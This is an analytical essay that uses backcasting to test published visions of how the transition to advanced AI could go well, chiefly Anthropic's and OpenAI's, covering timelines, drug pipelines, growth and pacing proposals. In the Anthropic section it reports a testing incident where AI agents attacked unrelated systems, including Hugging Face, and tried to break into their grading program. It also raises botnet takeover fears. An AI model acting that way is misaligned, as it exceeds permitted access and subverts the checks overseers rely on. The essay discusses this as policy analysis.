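# Working backwards from a good outcome of the transition to advanced AI

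## What working backwards means and how the visions are tested

Backcasting is a planning method that starts from a future people want and reasons back, step by step, to the present. Energy researchers developed it in the 1970s and 1980s, and planners have since applied it to transport, food, land use and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). AI companies, researchers and governments have published accounts of how the arrival of advanced AI could go well. Backcasting from such an account means asking which conditions would have to be met, in what order and by when, to reach its good outcome.

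### Planning from the end

The method began as a protest against forecasts. Official energy studies in the 1970s extended past trends to project steeply rising demand, to be met by large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants. The American energy analyst Amory Lovins instead described a desirable energy system, with low demand and renewable supply, and then asked which policies would lead to it. John Robinson, working in Canada, named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982), which proposed setting policy goals first and then determining how to meet them. His *Futures under glass* (1990) extended it to environment and development problems 20 to 100 years ahead. *Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014) quotes Robinson's description of backcasting as concerned with "how desirable futures can be attained" rather than with which futures are likely.

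A forecaster asks where present trends lead, while a backcaster asks which decisions would lead somewhere else. The two methods complement each other, since a planner needs a forecast to know how far present trends will miss the goal. They are also easy to confuse. According to the sustainability outlet Trellis, Lovins's low-demand path came within 4% of actual American energy use in 2000, and people still describe it as a forecast, though it was explicitly not one. The close match is weak evidence for backcasting, because demand could have ended up there for reasons that had little to do with his policies.

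*Backcasting as a Tool for Sustainable Transport Policy Making* (Geurs and van Wee, 2004) sets out the seven steps of Robinson's 1990 outline. The planner decides the purpose and scope, turns them into goals (with numbers where possible), describes the present system, and states assumptions about outside factors such as economic growth. The planner then constructs the scenario, works out what behaviour, institutions and policies it requires, and checks its effects against the original goals. If the effects conflict with the goals, the planner repeats the process.

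Geurs and van Wee noticed that Robinson's outline and most of the studies that followed it left out when things had to happen between the first year and the last. Their case was Dutch transport, where the goal was to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 80% between 1990 and 2030. Renewing the whole stock of road vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft takes at least 15 to 30 years, so cleaner models had to start replacing old ones between 2000 and 2015. For the parts of the fleet that are slowest to renew, that deadline had already passed when Geurs and van Wee were writing.

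Working backwards can also reveal a condition that nobody set as a goal. Damsø and colleagues began with the target that the Danish Region of Zealand should run entirely on its own renewable energy by 2050. Demand was 96 petajoules in 2008 and would reach 187 by 2050 without intervention, while the region's renewable sources could supply 129. Zealand would therefore have to save at least 58 petajoules, and more to cover conversion losses. The researchers identified savings that would cut demand to 75 petajoules, so the target looked feasible in theory. But the region had no significant authority over energy planning, so municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have to carry out the plan.

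The guide from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) warns that optimism bias can persist even when people work backwards. It advises them to explore a range of possible futures before they pick the one they want.

### A trial on AI

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot workshop that applied backcasting to AI. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, hosted it with the Long Run Institute, which supplied the history. Twelve people met in Washington for seven hours on 12 June 2024. The group included senior business leaders, financiers, technologists, executive-branch staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had ties to one of the hosts.

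The organisers gave the participants ready-made end states because they had no shared picture of a good AI future and no time to develop one. Both scenarios are set in 2045. In Rising Choir, an open-source AI tool gathers the opinions of billions of people and lets them decide matters from local works to treaties, while humanoid robots do over 95% of daily tasks and the world economy has grown twentyfold. In The Singularis, people with and without AI enhancements live in harmony, everyone works about ten hours a week, and AI systems allocate resources.

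Each scenario went to one group, whose members had to imagine that it was 2045 and they had written a best-selling book on how the good future came about, including the key actions of 2025 to 2030 and the surprises along the way. A journalist who covers AI then interviewed each group's spokesperson as if the book had just come out. Over lunch, the Long Run Institute presented the history of technologies that displaced workers, of the booms and crashes around inventions such as electricity, and of the monopolies of the late 19th and early 20th centuries. The groups then reworked their paths.

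The Singularis group produced something like a chain of steps, in which patients demand AI implants and other augmentations for chronic illness or disability, regulators approve them, and treatment gradually becomes enhancement. The Rising Choir group spent much of its morning disputing the scenario, including whether such a tool would give enough weight to expert knowledge. By the closing session, the discussion had moved to policies for stopping AI monopolies that form too fast for ordinary antitrust law, getting technical expertise into government, and making rules among many countries. These themes are sensible, but the proceedings contain no dated sequence of milestones.

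Lempert and colleagues think the histories widened the afternoon's discussion. They may have, but both groups heard the same histories at the same point in the day, so the design can't separate that effect from the effect of a morning's practice. The organisers made no formal evaluation. They recommend comparing workshops with and without the history, letting participants write their own scenarios, and inviting a wider range of people. A bigger limitation is that the exercise leaves out the hardest part of the transition. The organisers chose to set aside the existential risks of human-level AI, and Rising Choir assumes that no such AI exists in 2045.

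Participants in a later workshop did choose the outcome they worked back from. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes how they pictured the world they wanted in ten years and reasoned back to the openness and governance that could make it possible. They agreed on themes such as economic justice, human connection, democratic governance and sustainability, but some of the actions they proposed were in tension with one another. Values that general are easy to share, and they include no date or measurement that anyone could check.

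### The basic terms

A forecast can shift by decades if its terms are loosely defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answer for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, the median was 2116, 69 years later.

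*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition based on economically valuable work. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The difference matters because a vision can include AGI but rule out superintelligence.

*Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or society intend. Correcting a system becomes difficult when developers can no longer judge its answers. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), therefore treats "scalable alignment" as a separate condition. Scalable alignment is a method that still works at capability levels where humans cannot give accurate feedback.

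*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces its own more capable successors. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI began to speed up AI research. CFG sets the threshold at AI agents that can make the whole research and development process at least three times as fast. If that happens, a backcaster has to fit every other step on the path into less time, including the slow ones that need legislatures or treaties.

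*Compute* means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. *Verification* means the technical and legal ways one party checks that another is keeping an AI agreement. In one of CFG's conditions, at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, bind themselves to restrict AI models above some threshold. Without verification, each would have to trust that its rivals were complying. Large stocks of compute are an obvious first thing to check, because compute is expensive and physical, which makes it easier to count than ideas or software.

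### The questions put to every vision

With the terms fixed, six questions turn backcasting into a test that fits a company manifesto as well as a government plan:

1. What is the end state, and what is its date?
2. Does anyone build superintelligence, and if so when?
3. Who controls it, or whatever the most capable systems are?
4. How do people share the gains?
5. What must be true just before the end state, and what before that?
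6. What observation would show that the path is failing?

An end state is the condition of the world that a vision describes as good, though it may be only a stage on the way to a later one. Most of the method consists of answering the fifth question. The British government's facilitation worksheet *Backcasting* similarly asks what needed to happen and what had to happen earlier to enable it, then calls for marking the critical events on a timeline. The answers are milestones, which are observable conditions that must hold by some point for the end state to come about. One repeats the question until the answer is something that somebody could do now.

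On the last question, Sarma and colleagues suggest what a usable answer looks like. They want planners to choose triggers in advance, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Either event would require planners to revise any plan that assumes advanced AI will arrive slowly. A vision needs such triggers too, because without them its supporters will not find out in time that they have left the path to it.

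Authors rarely supply every milestone, so it matters whether a milestone is stated in the author's text or inferred from the vision by someone else. The author might reject an inferred one. In Rising Choir, the world economy grows twentyfold by 2045. Counting from the workshop in 2024, that implies average growth of about 15% a year, roughly five times the recent rate. If the economy stood still until 2035 and then boomed, the figure would be about 35%. The scenario contains neither number, but anyone who wants its end state has to accept growth rates like these.

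A second distinction is between necessary and helpful conditions. A condition is necessary if removing it leaves no route to the end state. Zealand cannot reach its target without energy savings, whereas selling its surplus wind power to the neighbouring capital region would only be helpful. Whether a condition is necessary depends on the rest of the plan. Zealand needs the savings because the planners insisted on self-sufficiency and ruled out imported biomass. Similarly, CFG treats scalable alignment as less critical in futures where AI never automates AI research, so it may be necessary for one vision and only helpful for another.

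### Why long chains are fragile

Counting the necessary steps matters because a path succeeds only if every one of them does. If a path has six such steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that all six succeed is 0.8^6, or about 26%. For the whole path to have a 50% chance, each step would need a chance of about 89%.

Real steps affect one another, so the correct calculation multiplies the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given that the first succeeded, and so on down the chain. In every row below, each step considered alone still has an 80% chance, and only the link between neighbouring steps changes.

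| Link between the steps | Chance that all six succeed |
|---|---|
| Each success lowers the next step's chance to 75% | 19% |
| None | 26% |
| Each success raises the next step's chance to 90% | 47% |
| One common cause decides all six | 80% |

Technical expertise in government could be such a common cause. It helps a state examine models, write workable rules and verify a treaty, so a state without it may fail at all three. Steps can also work against each other, as in a vision that relies on both a developer's long lead and the public release of powerful models. CFG notes that a long lead would give the developer more time for alignment, and that public release limits how large a lead anyone can hold.

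Some combinations may be impossible. CFG took nine yes-or-no conditions, which give 512 combinations, and discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, such as an AI arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research. Another team might have kept some of them.

The percentages in the table are illustrations too; nobody has measured such odds for any vision of advanced AI. The arithmetic is still useful for comparing plans with different structures. If only three of the six steps turn out to be necessary, the chance of success with independent steps rises from 26% to 51%. If all six are necessary but each has two independent routes, both with an 80% chance of working, it rises to about 78%. A plan with fallbacks can therefore be more likely to succeed than a shorter plan without them.

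### The seven cases

Some influential pictures of AI are hard to work backwards from because they don't describe much of an end state. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares several pictures that compete to shape policy, including two of this kind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute presents AI mainly as a threat to human survival and calls for strict limits, so its account is chiefly about what to avoid. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen presents technology as an unlimited source of growth, which gives a direction but no particular stopping point. Both views are still relevant to whether a path is safe or worth taking.

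The seven cases were easier to work with because each rests on published texts that describe a good outcome, or at least a good stage on the way to one. Three come from companies that build AI: Anthropic, OpenAI, and a group of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. Another pairs the governments of the United States and China, which can regulate AI, fund it or stop it. The remaining three come from researchers and writers outside those institutions. AI 2040: Plan A tests a policy with a detailed scenario. Viatopia aims for a good intermediate state, and the last case groups proposals for tool AI, defensive technology and gradual change.

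The seven cases were chosen more for their disagreement than for their popularity. Some of these authors want superintelligence soon, some want it later and under limits, and some hope to do without it for a long time or altogether. Broader surveys of positive visions and of the ways humanity might survive help show what the seven cases leave out. The selection still leans towards authors with money, office or a large readership, and most of them are American or British. People who expect to live with advanced AI without building or governing it have written far fewer plans of this kind.

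## Anthropic: from Machines of Loving Grace to pacing the frontier

Anthropic is an American company that makes the Claude AI models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, began his career as a biologist and has set out his hopes for AI in a series of long essays. The outcome he wants has barely changed in two years, but his views on how to reach it have changed a great deal. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes that outcome. His 2026 essays discuss the dangers on the way there, the laws he favours and, since September, the need to slow down.

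### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead. He defines it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and can direct robots and laboratory equipment. Its developer can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Powerful AI in this sense is well beyond AGI and close to superintelligence. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that another year or two of progress at the same rate would probably produce it.

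Amodei thinks a country of geniuses would need years to cure diseases, however fast it could think. He explains this with the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring pilots, and extra intelligence likewise stops helping once something else runs short. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and physicists lack data that only a bigger particle accelerator could supply. Even a perfect reasoner can't reliably predict chaotic systems, people and laws change slowly, and nobody can break the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by replacing animal experiments with better laboratory models.

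Amodei thinks biology has high returns to intelligence because a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of its progress. Most are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck, and many could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them in parallel. He guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years of progress into one, because experiments need some minimum number of rounds.

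The CRISPR story supports the claim that more talent would have led to some discoveries sooner. It can't show how many such discoveries remain, since nobody can count the ones people have missed. The tenfold figure is a guess, as Amodei says, and all his targets for the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI depend on it or something like it.

| Area | What he hopes for | How sure he is |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Nearly all natural infectious disease preventable or treatable, cancer cases and deaths down by 95% or more, Alzheimer's prevented, lifespan doubled to about 150 | Most confident here, though he says the list has no rigorous method behind it |
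| Mental health | Cures for most mental illness, and better mood and focus for everyone | Optimistic, but very uncertain about conditions that lie in the brain's structure |
| Poor countries | Perhaps half of the health benefits reach even the poorest, and economies grow 20% a year | Optimistic about health; calls the growth rate a "dream scenario" |
| Governance | Democracies hold the upper hand, and AI makes courts and public services fairer | Sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace |
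| Work and meaning | People have purpose and a livelihood when AI can do almost everything | Admits a lack of clear answers |

Two of these targets fit the timetable less well than he suggests. He reasons that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, so human science was on track to eliminate most cancer this century anyway. At that pace, the rate in 2100 would be 78% below its 2024 level, which is most of it. But a 95% fall would take 148 years, or about 15 with a tenfold speed-up, which is still well beyond his timetable.

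The growth target is also tight. Amodei hopes that 20% annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's current level in 5 to 10 years. Ten years would give about $12,400, which is close to China's level, but five would give only $5,000. Both figures assume a constant population, but Africa's is growing quickly. He adds that much of the rest of the developing world would pass the current US level of $75,000 per person. To do that in ten years, a country would have to start at about $12,000, which rules out most developing countries.

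Amodei is least sure about work. He isn't much worried about meaning, because he thinks people find it mainly in relationships, and they already enjoy games and sports even when others are better at them. He worries more about income. He expects people to stay employed as long as AI does only 90% of a job, because the remaining 10% becomes more valuable. In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that this no longer holds. He mentions a universal basic income, and an economy in which AI systems hand out resources to people, and says that all such schemes have "tons of possible problems".

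By June 2026 Amodei had proposed more measures for the transition, including insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If demand for labour falls permanently, he would fund long-term income support by taxing the relevant companies or capital gains. These proposals are a serious start on sharing the gains within a rich country. But he writes mainly about American policy, and an American tax would not by itself help a worker in Kenya who loses a job to an American model.

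### Working back from a cure for most diseases

Amodei has twice given a timeline for ending most disease, and both run from 2031 to 2036. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined everything on his list of health advances achieved in 7 to 12 years on an aggressive AI timeline. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. But the 2024 timeline counts 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI, so if that happens in 2027 or 2028, the window is slightly later, from 2032 to 2038.

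The schedule below assumes an easier version of the goal, in which patients in rich countries can get an effective treatment for most major diseases by the end of 2036. The times for the regulatory pipeline are Amodei's. The other durations are rough assumptions, and all the deadlines are inferences from these figures.

The last step is making and delivering the treatments. If that takes one year, regulators must approve them by the end of 2035. One year is enough only if the factories already exist. If a plant for a new kind of therapy takes three years to build and license, its owner has to start by the end of 2032, three years before learning whether the therapy will be approved.

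Drugs must go through trials before they are approved, and in June 2026 Amodei estimated that a candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to pass through the American or European regulatory pipeline. If it takes seven and a half years, candidates must enter the pipeline by the middle of 2028 to be approved by the end of 2035. If laboratory and animal work takes a year even with AI's help, the discoveries behind them must exist by the middle of 2027. For cures by the end of 2031, candidates would have had to enter the pipeline by the middle of 2024, before Amodei published his first essay.

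He replies that the pipeline is slow largely because most drugs barely work, so only huge trials can detect their benefit. Drugs with large effects need smaller trials and qualify for faster approval. Regulators cleared the COVID-19 vaccines in nine months, and he thinks a drug that works very well could get through the whole pipeline in about a year.

| What must be in place | Cures by end of 2036, present pipeline | Cures by end of 2036, one-year pipeline | Cures by end of 2031, one-year pipeline |
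|---|---|---|---|
| The underlying discovery | Mid-2027 | End of 2033 | End of 2028 |
| A candidate entering the pipeline | Mid-2028 | End of 2034 | End of 2029 |
| Approval | End of 2035 | End of 2035 | End of 2030 |
| Wide supply | End of 2036 | End of 2036 | End of 2031 |

All these dates assume that the candidate works, but most fail. As a rough industry average, about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. On the present pipeline, the replacement for a candidate that fails in 2032 would arrive around 2040, which leaves no time for a second attempt. Developers would therefore need many candidates for each disease at once. If each has a 10% chance, seven independent candidates give a 52% chance that at least one succeeds, and 22 give a 90% chance. For a hundred major diseases, that means 700 candidates by mid-2028 to cure about half of them, or 2,200 to cure about nine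 in ten. If AI tripled the success rate to 30%, two candidates per disease would be enough to cure about half of the diseases, and seven per disease would be enough to cure about nine in ten.

These figures are probably too optimistic. Drug candidates for one disease are often based on the same theory of its cause, so they fail together if the theory is wrong, and the causes of Alzheimer's are still unclear. Approval also requires much less than a cure. As Amodei points out, the average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months.

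Waiting to see what happens to patients is the step that AI shortens least. AI can speed up the design of a molecule enormously and help regulators with paperwork, but a trial has to run until enough people have fallen ill or recovered. COVID-19 was spreading so fast that the vaccine trials collected their cases within months. If a disease instead strikes 1% of participants each year and researchers need 200 cases in the untreated group, they can follow 20,000 untreated people for one year or 4,000 for five. A larger, more expensive trial can therefore save some time, but not when a treatment has to begin ten years before the first symptoms or when a side effect takes ten years to appear.

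Amodei knows this and wants regulators to accept more surrogate endpoints, which are early signs, such as a substance in the blood, used in place of the outcome itself. He considers them particularly important for ageing and for diseases that destroy nerve cells. But someone first has to show that changing the sign changes the disease, which also takes a long trial unless old data already settle the question. For a slow disease, that trial would have to begin by about 2030 to be useful by 2036. Amodei concedes in a footnote that people might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years without being able to know that they had.

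The one-year pipeline may be realistic for infections and some cancers, where patients get better or worse quickly. It isn't realistic for Alzheimer's or ageing unless researchers develop surrogate endpoints first. This all applies to rich countries, but Amodei expects only about half of the health benefits to reach the poorest countries in 5 to 10 years, so most diseases would still be killing people there in 2036.

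### From safety tests to a slower pace

*Machines of Loving Grace* describes a world in which people have already dealt with the dangers of AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei turned to the dangers he had skipped, and set out to map them and plan how to defeat them. Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), quoted his warnings about AI-enabled authoritarianism and about China as the country most likely to overtake the United States. He named AI companies as the next tier of risk, since they control the data centres and the models and influence huge numbers of users.

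The June essay added a proposal for regulation. Amodei compares frontier models (the most capable ones) to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. In a summary of its accompanying framework, also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic opposes any federal law that would override state AI safety laws and is weaker than the company's own proposal.

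For medicine he wants nearly the reverse. He fears that a flood of new drugs will overwhelm the agencies, so he asks them to decide now which AI simulations and analyses they would accept in place of slow experiments. The disease backcast supports this, because without some such reform the discoveries would have to come by mid-2027 to meet the 2036 date.

By September he had decided that tests and rules were not enough without more time. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because recursive self-improvement was beginning. In 2024 he had expected self-improvement to matter less than people imagine, because limits other than intelligence would slow science in the outside world. Limits such as slow-growing cells may still hold back drug trials, but they don't stop a model's abilities from outrunning its developers' methods for checking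 it, the danger he now stresses.

His other reason was an incident during OpenAI's internal testing. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. One target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. The damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

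His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
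3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as possible, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

Pacing in this sense means that developers keep training models but take the time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He saw little point in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to show the faults that researchers needed to study.

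In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law with five principles: developers assess the risks of their models, testers and auditors check them, evaluators work inside the companies, a speed limit rules out full recursive self-improvement, and the frontier as a whole advances at a controlled pace. One measure is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. The total delay depends on the number of waits. If each wait adds its full length to the schedule, gaining the extra year or two would take between four and twelve waits. If a country of geniuses is only one or two models away, the waits would delay it by only a few months.

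If a slowdown delayed discoveries by one or two years, the cures in Amodei's 2024 vision would arrive one or two years later under the present pipeline. Shortening that pipeline from seven and a half years to one would bring them more than six years sooner. Faster trials would therefore do more for most of the health targets than refusing to slow down, and Amodei can consistently ask for both faster trials and a slowdown. A delay would still harm some patients, as Amodei knows well. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

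All of this depends on Amodei's belief that careful developers can make the risks of AI very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The complaint is fair, because Amodei supports the belief with a list of things that depend on the developer, such as how carefully it trains a model and whether it holds back one that looks wrong. The list shows that developers can affect the risk, but not how small they can make it. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he gives no test for deciding this.

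### Keeping a lead while slowing down

The 2024 essay also included a plan for dealing with rival states, which Amodei called an entente strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, deny them to its adversaries, scale up quickly and use AI to gain military superiority. It would offer to share AI's benefits with countries that support its strategy of promoting democracy, until even its worst adversaries would rather accept. Anthropic made a similar case in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, urging America to do nothing that helps China catch up. This advice to scale quickly seems to conflict with calls to slow down.

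Pacing and the entente strategy are easier to combine than they look, up to a point. Suppose the democracies are 12 months ahead and halve their speed, while China carries on as before. China draws level after two years, in which the democracies make one year's progress. They have gained 12 months for safety work, which equals their original lead. A leader that slows down alone can never gain more time than its lead without falling behind. Amodei's extra year or two therefore requires a lead at least that long, or a slower China. Export controls on chips can slow China without its consent, which is why he can ask for pacing and tighter controls in the same essay. The first two steps do not really conflict with the entente strategy.

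The third step fits less well. Limiting the pace of both countries would keep China in second place, under an American embargo on advanced chips. The coalition's leading advocate has also said he wants military superiority over its adversaries. The conditions for joining are another problem. In the June essay, Amodei would admit countries that are "less naturally aligned", but members must reject AI-powered repression. China's government could well see that as a demand to give up power.

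Rivals sometimes agree to limit their weapons, and experts in Fortune's report suggest nuclear arms control as a model for AI. China has its own reasons to fear a swarm of AI agents loose on the internet. In November Amodei welcomed a White House agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Both countries can cooperate in this way without giving up their positions in the race. An agreement on the speed of AI development would probably require the United States to give something up, such as some of its chip controls, and Amodei wants to keep those.

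Amodei took a similar position in December. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that he would support a pause only as a verifiable global freeze that includes China. EconoTimes, in *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), reported that he doubts such an agreement could last. He prefers other ways of slowing AI worldwide, including national rules, chip controls and limits on distillation (training one model on another's answers). So his plan is still mostly the entente strategy, with part of the lead used for safety.

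In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he questions whether the lead is worth so much. He asks which capabilities the United States has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model turns into military domination. The June essay gives a partial answer by comparing a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen fighting Second World War marines. That gap is so large that the comparison doesn't help a government decide whether to trade six months of its lead for a treaty.

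### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, a long-standing critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei means what he says but is the wrong person to say it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf mainly objects that the plan lets the industry regulate itself, under rules that suit Anthropic because it already follows them. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent for embedded evaluators, are effective because the state sends them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects that an evaluator embedded at Anthropic, and paid a fraction of what its employees earn, will sooner or later apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron until the energy company collapsed in scandal.

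Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. In its comments on the company's June report on recursive self-improvement, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had already pointed out that Anthropic reportedly filed for the share sale only days before it called for a slowdown.

Karpf is wrong to suggest that Amodei wants the state to stay away. Three months before Karpf's article, Amodei asked for a law under which outsiders would test models and the government could block them. The September essay calls on governments to make evaluators compulsory at other companies, and the November principles are an outline for legislation. Amodei has also written that he doubts AI can safely be left entirely to companies or entirely to governments. Anthropic couldn't pace the frontier alone even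 if it wanted to, because a company that slows down by itself loses ground to less careful rivals.

The rest of Karpf's objection still holds. Until a law passes, Anthropic chooses its own evaluators and can change the terms. A law modelled on its present practice would cost Anthropic less than its competitors, and Karpf is right that an executive's sincerity doesn't make his moral concerns and commercial interests the same. The speed limit on self-improvement is a better test of good faith, since it would bind the company with the strongest model first. But it would also keep weaker companies from using self-improvement to catch up, so even here Anthropic's interest is hard to separate from the public's. A regulator would answer Karpf's objection if it set the limits itself, paid the evaluators and could punish the company that proposed the limits. Amodei's proposals allow for such a regulator,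 but they don't require all of this.

The table sorts the main milestones by whether Amodei states them. "Missing" marks a condition that his end state requires but for which he gives no usable threshold or plan.

| Milestone | Timing | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists | 2027 or 2028, if progress continues | Stated |
| Outside evaluators work inside every frontier company | Anthropic committed in September 2026; others when governments require it | Stated |
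| Democracies limit the rate of unchecked AI progress | Early enough to gain a year or two before critical capabilities | Stated |
| The United States and China coordinate on AI safety | In parallel with the other steps | Stated |
| Candidate drugs for most major diseases enter the pipeline | Mid-2028 at present speed, end of 2034 with one-year approval | Inferred |
| Long trials of surrogate endpoints for slow diseases begin | About 2030 | Inferred |
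| China receives terms it could accept for a limit on speed | Before any global slowdown | Inferred |
| A lead large enough to spend on safety, with a figure | Before the democracies slow down | Missing |
| An income for people in countries that cannot tax AI companies | Before AI replaces most paid work | Missing |
| A test that would make Anthropic stop | Before recursive self-improvement is complete | Missing |

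## OpenAI: abundant superintelligence within agreed limits

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, hopes for much the same cures and growth as Anthropic. OpenAI's vision differs mainly in who gets to use the technology. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wants everyone to have superintelligence at little cost. In November 2026 he added the condition that AI companies should agree on how far such systems may exceed human ability.

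### What OpenAI hopes for

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI defined AGI as AI that is generally smarter than humans. It planned to release steadily stronger models so that people and governments could adapt to each one before the next arrived. It gave no dates, but thought a gradual transition would be safer than a sudden one.

Two years later, Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* opened by saying that "the takeoff has started". He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. AI would speed up AI research, and robots would build more robots, chip factories and data centres, until intelligence cost little more than the electricity it runs on. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but he thinks the world would grow rich fast enough to consider policies that were previously unrealistic. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz objected that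 Altman was reassuring people about a transition that goes badly by default. Altman mentions unsolved safety problems, but he spends far more of the essay on how manageable the transition will feel.

In 2026, Altman returned to how the gains from AI should be shared. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) says that governments may need new economic models and that the world needs huge amounts of AI infrastructure to bring costs down. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), written with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set the goal of a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. An OpenAI policy paper from April 2026 also suggested a public wealth fund to give citizens a share in AI-driven growth.

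A personal AGI would not provide an income, though, because if everyone has one, competition pushes the price of whatever it can make down towards the cost of running it. People would benefit from cheap goods, but profits would go to the owners of things that stay scarce, such as chips, energy and land. The wealth fund therefore matters more than the personal AGI to someone who has lost a wage, but like Amodei's proposed taxes, it would help only one country's citizens.

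### Which dates have passed

In October 2025 Altman announced internal goals of having an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. By June 2026 he and Pachocki had weakened the claim about the second date. They still wanted to build an automated researcher, but they said only that by March 2028 AI "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research together with its staff. The deadline for the intern has passed, but the term "research intern" is too vague to tell whether OpenAI met it.

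OpenAI's forecasts about science were too cautious, at least for mathematics. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) predicted very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was already announcing groundbreaking mathematical results from one of its models.

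| Date | Forecast or goal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | AI finds novel insights or makes very small discoveries | Exceeded in mathematics |
| September 2026 | An automated AI research intern | Date passed; the goal is too vague to judge |
| 2027 | Robots may do tasks in the real world | Still ahead |
| March 2028 | AI may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research | Still ahead |
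| 2028 onwards | AI makes more significant discoveries | Early in mathematics |
| 2030 | AI surpasses human intelligence | Still ahead |
| 2030s | Intelligence and energy become abundant | Still ahead |

The 2030 date comes from *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), which also notes that Altman's rivals expect this even sooner. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI, as Buntz reported in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI* (2026). In July, Altman said that people were now living in the singularity. Riemer and Peter dispute this in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026). Planners can't tell from either remark how much time is left, because neither comes with a way to test it.

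### Between alignment and abundance

Altman's path has two steps. Developers first solve the alignment problem, by which he means robustly guaranteeing that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. They then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He says little about what has to happen between these steps, but much of it follows from them.

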